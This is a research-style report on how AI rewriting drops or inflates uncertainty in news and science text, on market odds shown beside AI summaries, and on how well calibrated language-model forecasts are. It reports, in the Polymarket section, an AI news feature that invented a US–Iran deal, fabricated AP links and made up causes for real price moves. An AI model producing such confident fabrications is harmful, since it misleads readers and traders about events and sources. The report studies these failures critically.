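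The instruction about certainty mostly changed the direction of the errors. Out of 100 newspaper-style rewrites, the ordinary prompt produced about 40 that were too sure and 25 that were not sure enough. With all three instructions, about 42 were still distorted, split roughly equally between the two kinds. The average shift in certainty was close to zero, but someone who reads only one of the rewrites can still be misled, for example when "may" has become "is".

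Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise, because the judge reported shifts in 13% of pairs that were equally certain. The true rate is therefore likely to be lower, but the trial was too small, and its pairs too artificial, to justify simply subtracting 13 points.

Du and colleagues also found that an explicit instruction to preserve hedged statements reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. A vaguer request can make summaries overgeneralize more. Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to summarize 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 contained a broad generalization. With a simple prompt, 65 of the summaries contained one. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

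Changing the model's settings is not a clear solution either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralizations when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion at the lowest temperature, mostly claims made to sound more certain. Belem and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that alter the certainty, which would address individual errors instead of the average.

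### Why hedges disappear

Compression is one of several reasons that rewriting inflates certainty, at least in single sentences. Hedges take up words, and a sentence usually still makes sense without them. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often. But newspaper style still produced more inflation than paraphrase after they allowed for length, and several models inflated certainty in about half of the rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Compression may matter more when an assistant reduces a 900-word article to three lines, because it has to discard far more.

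Rewriting may also remove some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones increased slightly, but not enough to make up for the loss. A summary of an eyewitness interview could lose the witness's doubt in the same way, since people at the scene rarely use formal hedges.

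Journalistic convention may also help explain the shift toward certainty. When asked to write for a newspaper, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini made a similar change. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence" and had the lowest distortion rate on this task. Convention can't explain everything, because paraphrases with no journalistic element also shifted. Science reporters had a much lower distortion rate than the models, so the models weren't simply reproducing reporters' average habits, though they may have been exaggerating them.

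There is fairly good evidence that prior belief is not the main reason models strengthen or weaken scientific claims. Belem and colleagues asked models to judge each claim and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and whether the models strengthened or weakened the claim. There was no such test for the X-ray sentences, which describe individual patients the models have no information about.

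*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training rewards guessing. This could explain why assistants rarely say that they don't know, but it applies less directly to rewriting. A model that paraphrases "could be" doesn't have to guess how certain the claim is, because the source text already shows it. For the argument to explain rewriting too, a habit of sounding decisive would have to carry over from answering questions to restating other people's claims.

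Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident wording appeared after models were trained on human ratings, but that work also used question answering. Their own results do not fit a uniform push towards decisiveness, since Llama deflated X-ray sentences more often than it inflated them and GPT-5.4 did the same with newspaper-style findings. Training could still be responsible, because companies train their models differently, but there is little direct evidence for it. A direct test would give the same sentences to a model before and after its training on human ratings.

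### From "police said" to plain fact

None of these experiments used breaking news, and the results there may well be different. A news article is already in journalistic style, so an assistant has less reason to change the register and might distort it less. Like an X-ray report, the article also describes particular events that the model could not have learned about in training, and the X-ray sentences were distorted less often than the scientific ones. But the X-ray sentences were the ones that grew steadily more certain with repeated rewriting.

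Where a scientist would write "may", a reporter more often conveys uncertainty indirectly by naming a source, as in "police said" or "according to the ministry". In the ceasefire example, a mediator called the talks nearly finished. A summary that says "the talks are nearly finished" omits that the claim came from someone with an interest in making it.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, and found tentative claims rewritten as certain ones. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Some answers kept a hedge such as "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Invented names and numbers were not the main problem. The study gives examples of the error but doesn't show how common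 it is, because it covered 40 responses on one topic and a single author annotated them.

In a much larger study, *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026), three models summarized 2,000 news articles and also retold them as stories from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator. Model judges found that 44.9% of the summaries and 34.0% of the stories contained claims that had lost their attribution. These figures are averages over three judges whose strictness varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points for the summaries, so the true share of summaries could be far from 45%. The number of attribution phrases, counted separately without model judges, also fell.

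The comparison between summaries and stories is less informative than it looks. Park and colleagues excused changes that suited a story's narrator, but they could not excuse changes in summaries on those grounds. The summaries also averaged about 300 words. A two-sentence answer from an assistant has less room for attribution, so it may well lose more.

Ordinary fact-checking misses these losses because the claim itself survives, so a factuality metric marks the rewrite as correct. *FACTWASH* (2026) calls this "factwashing". The paper studies AI systems that save notes for later use, and its results suggest that how often this happens depends heavily on the type of text. In its sample, 55% of notes based on conversational hearsay lost the signs that they were hearsay, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. Early reports from the scene of an event probably resemble the hearsay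 more than the email.

Even a hedge that survives rewriting may have little effect on the next model that reads it. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon gave models a stored claim that an employee, Alice, was an administrator, and asked them to approve or refuse her requests for access. The models mostly refused when the claim included "probably" or "rumor has it", and approved the requests when it had no hedge. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference for four of the five models. "Reportedly" was among the weakest hedges, and most models treated it like a plain assertion. The study used constructed office scenarios with no human readers, but "reportedly" is common in news, and assistants increasingly work from text that another model has processed.

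In the same experiments, two commercial memory products kept a once-true remark as an unqualified fact when nobody had told them it was out of date. This resembles the old death tolls in answers about the Myanmar earthquake. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) describes a test set of news-style timelines in which later reports overturn plausible early ones. But the reference summaries describe the final state of the event, so the test set is better suited to testing whether a model catches up with a correction than whether it sounded suitably unsure beforehand.

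### What helps doubt survive

If compression discards whatever looks incidental, making the doubt look essential might help preserve it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this with 60 short claims, each with a source and a degree of certainty. These details appeared either in brackets after the claim or on separate lines labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then compressed each claim, together with seven filler notes, into a total of 25 words or, in a harsher condition, 12. A model that did not know which version had been used then checked whether the doubt was still there.

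| Model | Doubt survived, in brackets | Doubt survived, labelled | Claims favouring brackets | Claims favouring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% | 2 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% | 8 | 30 |

Labels improved results by about 15 percentage points on both models. Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku, where labels improved results by 15.6 points. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stated 28% of the bracketed claims as fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones.

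The labelled notes were slightly longer, so Kwon also tried padding the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence, which did not help on either model. Writing the doubt as full sentences ("This came from...") seemed to work about as well as labelling it. A news publisher could similarly write "The ministry has not allowed independent checks" as its own sentence instead of putting "unverified" in brackets. It is uncertain whether this would work for news, because the notes were artificial, both models came from Anthropic, and the advantage was small when the model had more room. Even with labels, Haiku dropped the doubt more than half the time.

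The labels also helped least with claims whose sources disagreed, with a smaller gain on Haiku and essentially none on Sonnet. One note said that a client was Helsinki's responsibility according to the sales team but Berlin's according to the account plan. Both had to fit on a single "source" line, so the disagreement was squeezed into the kind of cramped phrase the labels were meant to avoid.

Sources often disagree early in a news story, and models handle disagreement poorly even when they don't have to compress the text. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by at least one page and contradicted by another. A claim that acknowledged both sides counted as supported by both. Prompts that asked for a more balanced answer barely helped. With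 the strongest prompt, the share of conflicting claims fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3 32B. Kwon's labelled notes might work better with a separate line for each source, but nobody has tried that format yet.

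## AI news summaries and market odds on the same page

Some products show a market's odds beside news written by a language model. The model may drop a hedge when it rewrites a story, but it doesn't rewrite the odds, so in principle readers could use them to notice when the text sounds too sure. On Polymarket's own site, many market pages have an experimental feature called Market Context, a timeline of AI-written news entries that each come with an explanation of how the news affected the price.

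The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed these timelines in *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). The analysis covers 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. Their timelines held more than 65,000 entries, an average of over 400 per market.

### A deal that nobody had reported

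One entry concerned the war between the United States and Iran, which had begun in February 2026. By 23 May a ceasefire was in place and Pakistan was mediating talks. The entry for that day stated that the two countries had reached a deal, and gave the *Financial Times* as its source. No news organization had reported a deal, because there wasn't one. CJR traced the error through three texts:

1. The *Financial Times* reported that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, and that President Trump put the odds at 50/50.
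2. Pravda Trump, a website in a pro-Russian influence network, turned this into a finished deal.
3. Polymarket's entry repeated the finished deal under the *Financial Times*'s name, with a link that led to Pravda Trump.

As far as CJR could tell, the software had worked from Pravda Trump's page, not the newspaper's article. If so, the model may not have inflated anything, since its summary could have been exactly as certain as the page it summarized. The failure lay in the choice of source and the false label. Belem and colleagues suggested comparing each rewrite with its source, but this entry would have passed that check unless the checker had gone back to the original article.

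Other outlets retold the same report that day and kept most of the doubt. The Financial Express' *US and Iran close to extending ceasefire by 60 days* (2026) reported that mediators "believe they are nearing agreement". Iran International's *US, Iran close to 60-day ceasefire extension deal* (2026) was a little firmer and described the two countries as "close" to an extension, but it still attributed this to mediators and people briefed on the talks.

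### What traders thought that night

Orrery's *US announces new Iran agreement/ceasefire extension by May 31?*, a page on a site that republishes Polymarket data, recorded prices for several related contracts at 10:27 p.m. Washington time on 23 May. The contract closest to the entry's claim would pay out if the US government announced a ceasefire extension or a new agreement by the end of that day. It was priced at 16 cents with about an hour and a half left. If Washington had already announced a deal, the price would have been close to a dollar, so anyone who compared the two had good reason to doubt the entry.

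CJR does not give the hour the entry appeared, and prices moved a lot that day. Trump posted on 23 May that an agreement was "largely negotiated", and Octagon AI (2026), a vendor of market analysis, identifies the post as the main cause of a jump in the price of a nuclear deal. Polymarket's late-evening prices probably reflect the post too.

The price also depended on what counted as a deal. The first four rows below come from Orrery, and the last is Octagon AI's figure for the same day.

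| Event and deadline | Price as a probability |
|---|---|
| US announces a ceasefire extension or new agreement by 23 May | 16% |
| The same, by 26 May | 76% |
| The same, by 31 May | 84% |
| Permanent US–Iran peace deal by 31 May | 63% |
| US–Iran nuclear deal before June | 8% |

The last three contracts have the same deadline, but their prices range from 84% to 8%. A sentence like "the US and Iran are close to a deal" could refer to any of them, so anyone matching a price to a sentence has to read the contract's rules first. The rules for the announcement contracts explicitly excluded statements that the parties were "getting closer" to a deal, which is roughly what the *Financial Times* had reported.

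The 84% figure also came from a thin market, meaning it had so little money or so few traders that a small trade would move the price. Only about $21,000 was on offer on both sides, and Orrery advised readers to treat the 84% as a soft estimate.

Traders also turned out to be too optimistic. Tehran had not yet approved the latest proposal on 25 May, according to Semafor's *Iran deal status remains uncertain* (2026). Orrery's *US announces new Iran agreement/ceasefire extension by May 30?* shows that the 30 May contract resolved to "no", so the 26 May contract must have too. Pakistan's prime minister announced an agreement on 14 June, and RFE/RL's *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* reports that Trump signed it three days later. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the announcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End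 War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

On the question of an announcement by 26 May, a reader who believed Polymarket's entry would have had a Brier score of about 1, the worst possible. The market's 76% scored 0.58, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Showing the market's high price on the same page would therefore not have given readers an accurate picture either, though one event is little evidence of whether traders generally do better than a coin flip.

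The price was also hard to keep up with. Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by May 26, 2026?* (2026) put the chance of a deal by that date at 14% on Friday afternoon and 50% by late Saturday. On Sunday afternoon, Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 7, 2026?* (2026) put the chance at only 36%, even though it allowed twelve more days. A summary whose wording matched Saturday night's price would have sounded too confident to traders less than a day later.

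### Invented causes for real price changes

In the market on the 2028 presidential election, one entry reported that Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running and that investors were reassessing her electability. She has never announced a run. Six weeks later, another entry reported a fundraising shortfall so severe that her price fell by 40%. Both entries cited the Associated Press (AP) and linked to pages that don't exist, and her name was misspelled in the second link.

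According to other entries, Pete Buttigieg withdrew from the 2028 race, and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and then won it in September. Pennsylvania held no election for governor in 2025.

CJR sent the AP 353 links from the timelines, and a spokesperson confirmed that none was an authentic AP story. Nearly a third of the markets with entries had at least one false AP link, and election markets had the most errors. Some citations led to real pages but named the wrong outlet, such as one labelled Reuters that went to a local sports radio station. The network that includes Pravda Trump appeared more than a thousand times, dozens of them under the label of another outlet, such as Reuters or the *Wall Street Journal*.

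CJR calls the timelines "saturated with hallucinations" but gives no overall error rate. If each of the 353 links appeared once, they would account for about half a percent of the entries. The true share of faulty entries must be higher because it also includes wrong labels and misreported articles, but nobody has checked a random sample. Readers may also see errors more often than the average suggests, because the timelines appear more often on the most prominent markets.

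The price explanations are a more unusual problem. In a typical one, an event is described as "causing his market price to tumble". As CJR points out, the price changes came from real trades even when the events were imaginary. A reader who checks the chart will see that the price did fall and may take this as confirmation of the story. The software may start from a price change and then look for news that could account for it. If the search finds nothing suitable, the model may invent something, much as the assistants in the EBU's study filled gaps with explanation. This is speculation, because Polymarket did not answer CJR's questions and the site's code shows only that the search results come from Linkup, a company that sells web search to AI developers.

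A line of small text on Polymarket describes the feature as experimental and AI-generated and says it is not trading advice, but does not warn that entries may be false. The terms of use require customers to confirm that they do not rely on the site's information for any purpose, although the chief executive has called Polymarket "the global truth machine". David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CJR that such terms make it harder for a user to sue but would not stop a state attorney general from bringing a deceptive-practices case, or the *Financial Times* from suing over the use of its name.

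### Could a false summary move the price?

A false entry could start a loop. For example, a trader might read that the US and Iran have reached a deal and buy the contract, which raises the price. The software might then write an entry explaining the rise, and a news organization might quote the higher price as evidence that a deal is likely. Alethea, a company that sells protection against online disinformation, warns of a similar process, in which false claims circulate until they look like an emerging consensus.

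Nobody has shown the whole loop happening, or even its first step. CJR documents false text and real price changes on the same pages, but doesn't show that anyone traded because of the text. Trump's post is an obvious alternative explanation for the jump in prices on 23 May. A better test would check whether trades followed within minutes of false entries that had no real news around them. The Tow Center's data and Polymarket's trading records are both public, so a researcher could try this if the entries' timestamps are precise enough.

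Some evidence comes from false news in general. In August 2026, a 21-year-old released invented election polls under the name Median Strategies. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that several media organizations treated the polls as real and that Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared one that put her ahead. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, said the markets "barely reacted at all" because traders lose money if they act on bad information.

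That is a reasonable argument, but Kalshi has an interest in making it. Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist quoted in the same article, thinks election markets mostly react late to polls and news stories. He worked for David Crowley, who won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor after both the polls and Kalshi's odds had shown him as a long shot. If Vale is right, a false story could move prices whenever traders believe it. Both views could be right, since traders might dismiss an unknown pollster but still believe a claim attributed to the *Financial Times*.

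The timelines are one of several sources of doubtful text around these markets. An earlier CJR article described X accounts that Polymarket pays for partnerships. One of them links to a site full of stories about Polymarket events, and a detection tool marked several of those stories as entirely AI-generated. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* (2026) reports that Polymarket's and Kalshi's social media accounts have both spread false or misleading claims to millions of people.

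### Kalshi's World Cup odds in ChatGPT

In July 2026, during the football World Cup, OpenAI tried a more limited combination. When users asked ChatGPT about certain upcoming matches, it showed a card with each team's chance of winning according to Kalshi. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* describes this as OpenAI's first partnership with a regulated betting exchange. Neither company promoted it.

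DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* tested the feature. A search for "France vs Spain World Cup" produced a card giving France a 59% chance of reaching the final and Spain 41%. The card for the other semi-final gave England 55% and Argentina 45%. The figures differed from Kalshi's own prices by about one percentage point, which suggests the cards were slightly behind the market. Each card was labeled "Source: Kalshi", but users couldn't click the label, and Kalshi did not appear in the list of linked sources under the answer. Someone who wanted to see the contract's rules or how much money was behind the price had to find the market themselves.

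According to OpenAI's help page, the feature covered only the World Cup, and users could not place bets through ChatGPT. Searches for "World Cup winner" or "World Cup England" produced no odds, nor did searches for particular baseball or American football games.

Both favourites lost, and Spain and Argentina reached the final (Fortune, 2026). The two losses are only weak evidence against the odds, because Kalshi's prices implied an 18% chance that both favourites would go out, if the matches were independent. The card let users see that France was only a modest favourite, which a sentence like "France are expected to win" would not have conveyed.

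Unlike Polymarket's timelines, ChatGPT's display kept the market's odds separate from the model's writing, and no model had to explain why the odds had moved. But the tests covered the cards and did not compare them with what ChatGPT wrote about the matches, so it is unknown whether having the odds available made the wording better calibrated. A model could show a 59% chance of France winning in a card and still describe the win as certain in the text below.

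There is no sign that OpenAI has extended the feature to other events. The help page that described it, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, no longer mentions Kalshi, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from late September to the end of October list nothing similar. But OpenAI did not publicize the first version, so the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that it hasn't tried another.

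### Where else the odds appear

Both exchanges have made many such deals, some with technology companies and some with news organizations.

| Company | Exchange | Where the odds appear | Date of deal or launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Polymarket | Beside AI news summaries | 2024 |
| Google | Both | Google Finance and search results | November 2025 |
| CNN | Kalshi | News broadcasts | December 2025 |
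| CNBC | Kalshi | Broadcasts and articles | December 2025 |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | *Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's*, MarketWatch | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kalshi | ChatGPT cards for World Cup matches | July 2026 |
| The Weather Company | Kalshi | Weather Channel app and website | August 2026 |

The Perplexity arrangement was the closest forerunner of Polymarket's timelines. Blockworks' *Polymarket to provide AI news summaries with Perplexity AI partnership* quotes Perplexity's promise of "news summaries paired with real-time probability predictions", including for elections. That is broader than the sports card OpenAI later allowed, which doesn't cover politics or war. Google's data feed lets Google Finance users ask about future events and see how the odds have changed.

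PPC Land reports that Google News showed Polymarket bets among its news articles in early 2026, including a bet on how many ships would get through a waterway. Users could also select Polymarket as a news source. Google treated this as an error and corrected it.

Kalshi will use The Weather Company's data to settle some of its weather contracts, while the company shows Kalshi's odds to its own audience (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). Traders probably rely on weather forecasts when they bet, so a user who sees a forecast of rain and a high price on rain may be looking at much the same information twice.

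### When people put prices into words

On 2 June 2026, CNBC published an article with a headline that began "Traders say Karen Bass and Spencer Pratt will advance to runoff". Bass was running for re-election as mayor of Los Angeles, and Pratt, a Republican, did not advance. *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026) cites the headline in criticizing the networks' deals but does not give the market price, so it is unclear how far CNBC overstated the odds.

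"Will" was too strong unless the price was nearly a dollar. At 90 cents, traders would still have been giving Pratt a one-in-ten chance of missing the runoff. The headline also covered two events, and if separate contracts had put each candidate at 90%, the chance of both advancing could have been as low as 80%.

In the rewriting experiments, summaries often dropped "police said" and kept the claim. CNBC's headline instead kept the attribution to traders but dropped their uncertainty. Readers had no way of knowing that "will advance" referred to a probability, and an assistant that later summarized the headline faithfully would have had no hedge to preserve.

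CNN's presenters showed market odds but made them sound higher than they were. In January 2026, a Kalshi contract implied a 43% chance that Trump would acquire part of Greenland. John Berman called this "a pretty high chance", and Harry Enten, the network's chief data analyst, agreed that it was very high. They may have meant high for such an unusual event, but the odds still implied that he was more likely to fail than succeed.

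Blockworks made a different mistake in its article about Perplexity. When Kamala Harris was at 51% on Polymarket, it reported that 51% of bettors believed she would beat Trump. The 51% was a price, which doesn't measure the share of bettors who expected her to win. If every trader had given her a 51% chance, all of them would have considered her the favourite.

Officials worry that voters will misread odds in similar ways. Before the US midterm elections, Fortune (2026) reported that election administrators were discussing how to teach the public that market odds differ from polls and vote counts.

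### Who profits from showing the odds

CNBC has a financial reason to make Kalshi's odds look important. It owns a minority stake in Kalshi, and according to Rupar and Legum, it is paid both for using Kalshi's data and when viewers become Kalshi customers. The network often discloses a commercial relationship, but Rupar and Legum found at least 22 pieces about Kalshi with no disclosure. In one segment, a presenter told a candidate for governor of California that he had a 9.5% chance on Kalshi, while the screen showed a code that viewers could scan to reach Kalshi. Nobody mentioned the relationship during the segment.

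CNN featured Kalshi in at least 115 segments between December and early July. In those segments, Enten often suggested that Kalshi's odds were more accurate than other sources because traders "put their money where their mouth is". Rupar and Legum object that CNN did not tell viewers that politics makes up only 4% of trading on Kalshi. They don't show that the deals changed how either network worded its reports. Showing that would require comparing how networks with and without a deal report the same prices.

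The Jordan Center for Journalism Advocacy and Innovation at the University of Mississippi objects to such partnerships even when outlets disclose them. Its director, Steven Herman, warned that outlets could skew coverage to create volatility in the markets, and that people might game the markets to influence the events being reported (quoted in Keys, 2026, *Researchers*). The center wants news organizations to rule out financial ties with betting companies. The AP, which had to disown the false links on Polymarket, has a data-sharing deal with Kalshi.

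OpenAI has not disclosed its terms for showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT, including whether either company paid the other. Dellinger (2026), in *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things*, notes that OpenAI promises to label advertisements as sponsored, so it presumably did not consider the odds an advertisement. He also argues that market odds have little informational purpose except betting. That goes too far, since a fan who doesn't intend to bet still learns something from seeing France at 59%. But the label "Source: Kalshi" shows only where the number came from, not whether Kalshi paid to put it there.

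## What models say when asked for a probability

Language models can give their own odds instead of quoting a market's. A model asked for the probability that two governments will sign a ceasefire this month will usually give a number. If such numbers are good, the overconfident sentences in its summaries are mainly a problem of wording, but if they are poor, the model would mislead readers even if it conveyed its own judgement faithfully.

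### 300 questions from Kalshi

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on questions from KalshiBench, a set of 1,531 questions that Kalshi had already settled. To stop models from remembering the answers, Nel used only questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. Nel also kept at most two questions from any recurring series, then drew 300 at random. Most were about sport, politics or entertainment, and 40% resolved to "yes".

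The models received each question and its resolution rules, but no news or market prices. They had to answer yes or no, then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". The prompt instructed them to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

Nel's main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the forecasts into ten groups (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average forecast in each group, $\bar p_b$, with the share of events that happened, $\bar y_b$. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

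$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a probability above 90%, with an average of 95%. Only 14 of them (70%) happened, a gap of 25 percentage points.

| Model | Correct answers | ECE | Brier score | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
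| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

Answering 40% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude did better. GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting, did worst. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

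The last two columns cast doubt on the second conclusion. A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%, and Claude nearly always did. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but put "yes" below 50% only once, so it was probably reporting its confidence in whichever answer it had given. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and was right, its Brier score should have been 0.0025, but Nel's scoring would have treated the 95% as the probability of "yes" and produced a score of 0.9025. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

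Nel also reports figures that largely avoid this problem. They compare each model's average confidence, based on how far its probabilities were from 50% in either direction, with how often its answers were right. Claude's average confidence was 74% and its accuracy was 69%. The figures were 80% and 65% for GPT-5.2, and 82% and 66% for Qwen. All five models were still overconfident, by about 5 to 16 percentage points, but for most of them this gap was much smaller than their ECE.

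Nel also didn't compare the same model with and without extra reasoning. Metaculus did, in a tournament for forecasting bots that ran from January to April 2026. It entered standard and higher-reasoning versions of eight models, and the higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. The eight results aren't fully independent, because the pairs answered the same questions, and the score measures overall accuracy rather than calibration alone. The tournament is still better evidence than KalshiBench about the effect of reasoning.

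### Forecasts made with the price in view

KalshiBench gave its models no news, so it is weak evidence about assistants that can search the web, and the models it tested are now about a year old. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes ForecastBench, a live test with 500 new questions every two weeks. All the questions concern future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half come from data series such as economic statistics, and the other half from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms.

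For the market questions, the organizers run their own models twice, once with the platform's forecast from about ten days earlier and once without it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compares the two. The scores below are from 11 August 2026 and use the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Market price available? | Brier Index |
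|---|---|---|
| Organizers' own models | No | 51.5 |
| Organizers' own models | Yes | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeated the price shown | Yes | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (forecasts from July 2024) | Yes | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | Yes | 76.6 |

Without the price, the organizers' models scored little better than if they had answered 50% to every question. These runs also had no access to news, so an assistant with a search tool should do better. With the price, the models scored about 16 points higher, but they would have done better still by repeating it.

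Copying a market price can look like skill because the price already reflects traders' judgments. A model that is given a price of 37% and returns 37% will get about the same Brier score as the market, which is usually good, without estimating anything itself. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Copying would be good enough for a reader when a good market exists, but most claims in the news have no market, and a model's score from copying doesn't show how well it would estimate their probabilities.

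A model that can search may still use market prices even if it isn't given them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, but in explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on the same questions is a fairer measure of what the forecaster adds. Dominus did this for 527 entries on ForecastBench, using the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was slightly more accurate than the older price in the prompts. Of these entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck.

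Two entries came close, Cassi's and the superforecasters'. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it ranked highly on much the same data. Beating the market is also hard on this benchmark because about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which left little room for a better forecast.

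### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Cassi's system breaks each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

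Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, these are real weaknesses.

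Metaculus avoids the first of them by recruiting ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", for each tournament and giving them the same questions as the bots at about the same time. It hides the Pros' forecasts, so the bots can't copy them, though bots may still find other forecasts online. The head-to-head score for a question that resolves to "yes" is

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}}\right)$$

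so a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots averaged −20.0. That is roughly like giving the eventual outcome 41% when the Pros gave it 50%. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 2.4. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to separate from luck.

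The results for individuals were less even, with four of the ten Pros beating every bot in the summer tournament. Adding more bots to the team made its forecasts worse, and the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the average bot is well behind the best ones.

Most people use a general-purpose model with a short prompt, not a specialized forecasting system, so the performance of simple setups matters for news assistants. In spring, the best of Metaculus' own simple bots, which searched for news and then ran one standard prompt, came 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans, and that general models are about six months behind those systems. So by late 2026, the best systems can produce estimates worth telling readers about, at least on the fairly short-term questions used in tournaments.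 It is still unclear whether an ordinary assistant does so consistently, and how easily its context skews its estimates.

### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model can give probabilities that each seem reasonable but can't all be right. To test this, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if different users were asking.

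In one of the worse cases, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave these answers, where $z$ is the next day's return in units of the stock's usual daily variation:

- $z$ between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- $z$ between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- $z$ between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two ranges together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. If these were prices for contracts that pay $1, a trader could buy the first two for 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. One of the first two would cover any payout owed on the third, so the trader would keep 3.34 cents whatever the stock did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it.

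Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked across all the bets. In the example, the trader stakes a dollar on each of three contracts, so the profit is about 1.1 cents per dollar. The measure is also the smallest error that could explain the contradiction, if the error is spread as evenly as possible. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would make them consistent.

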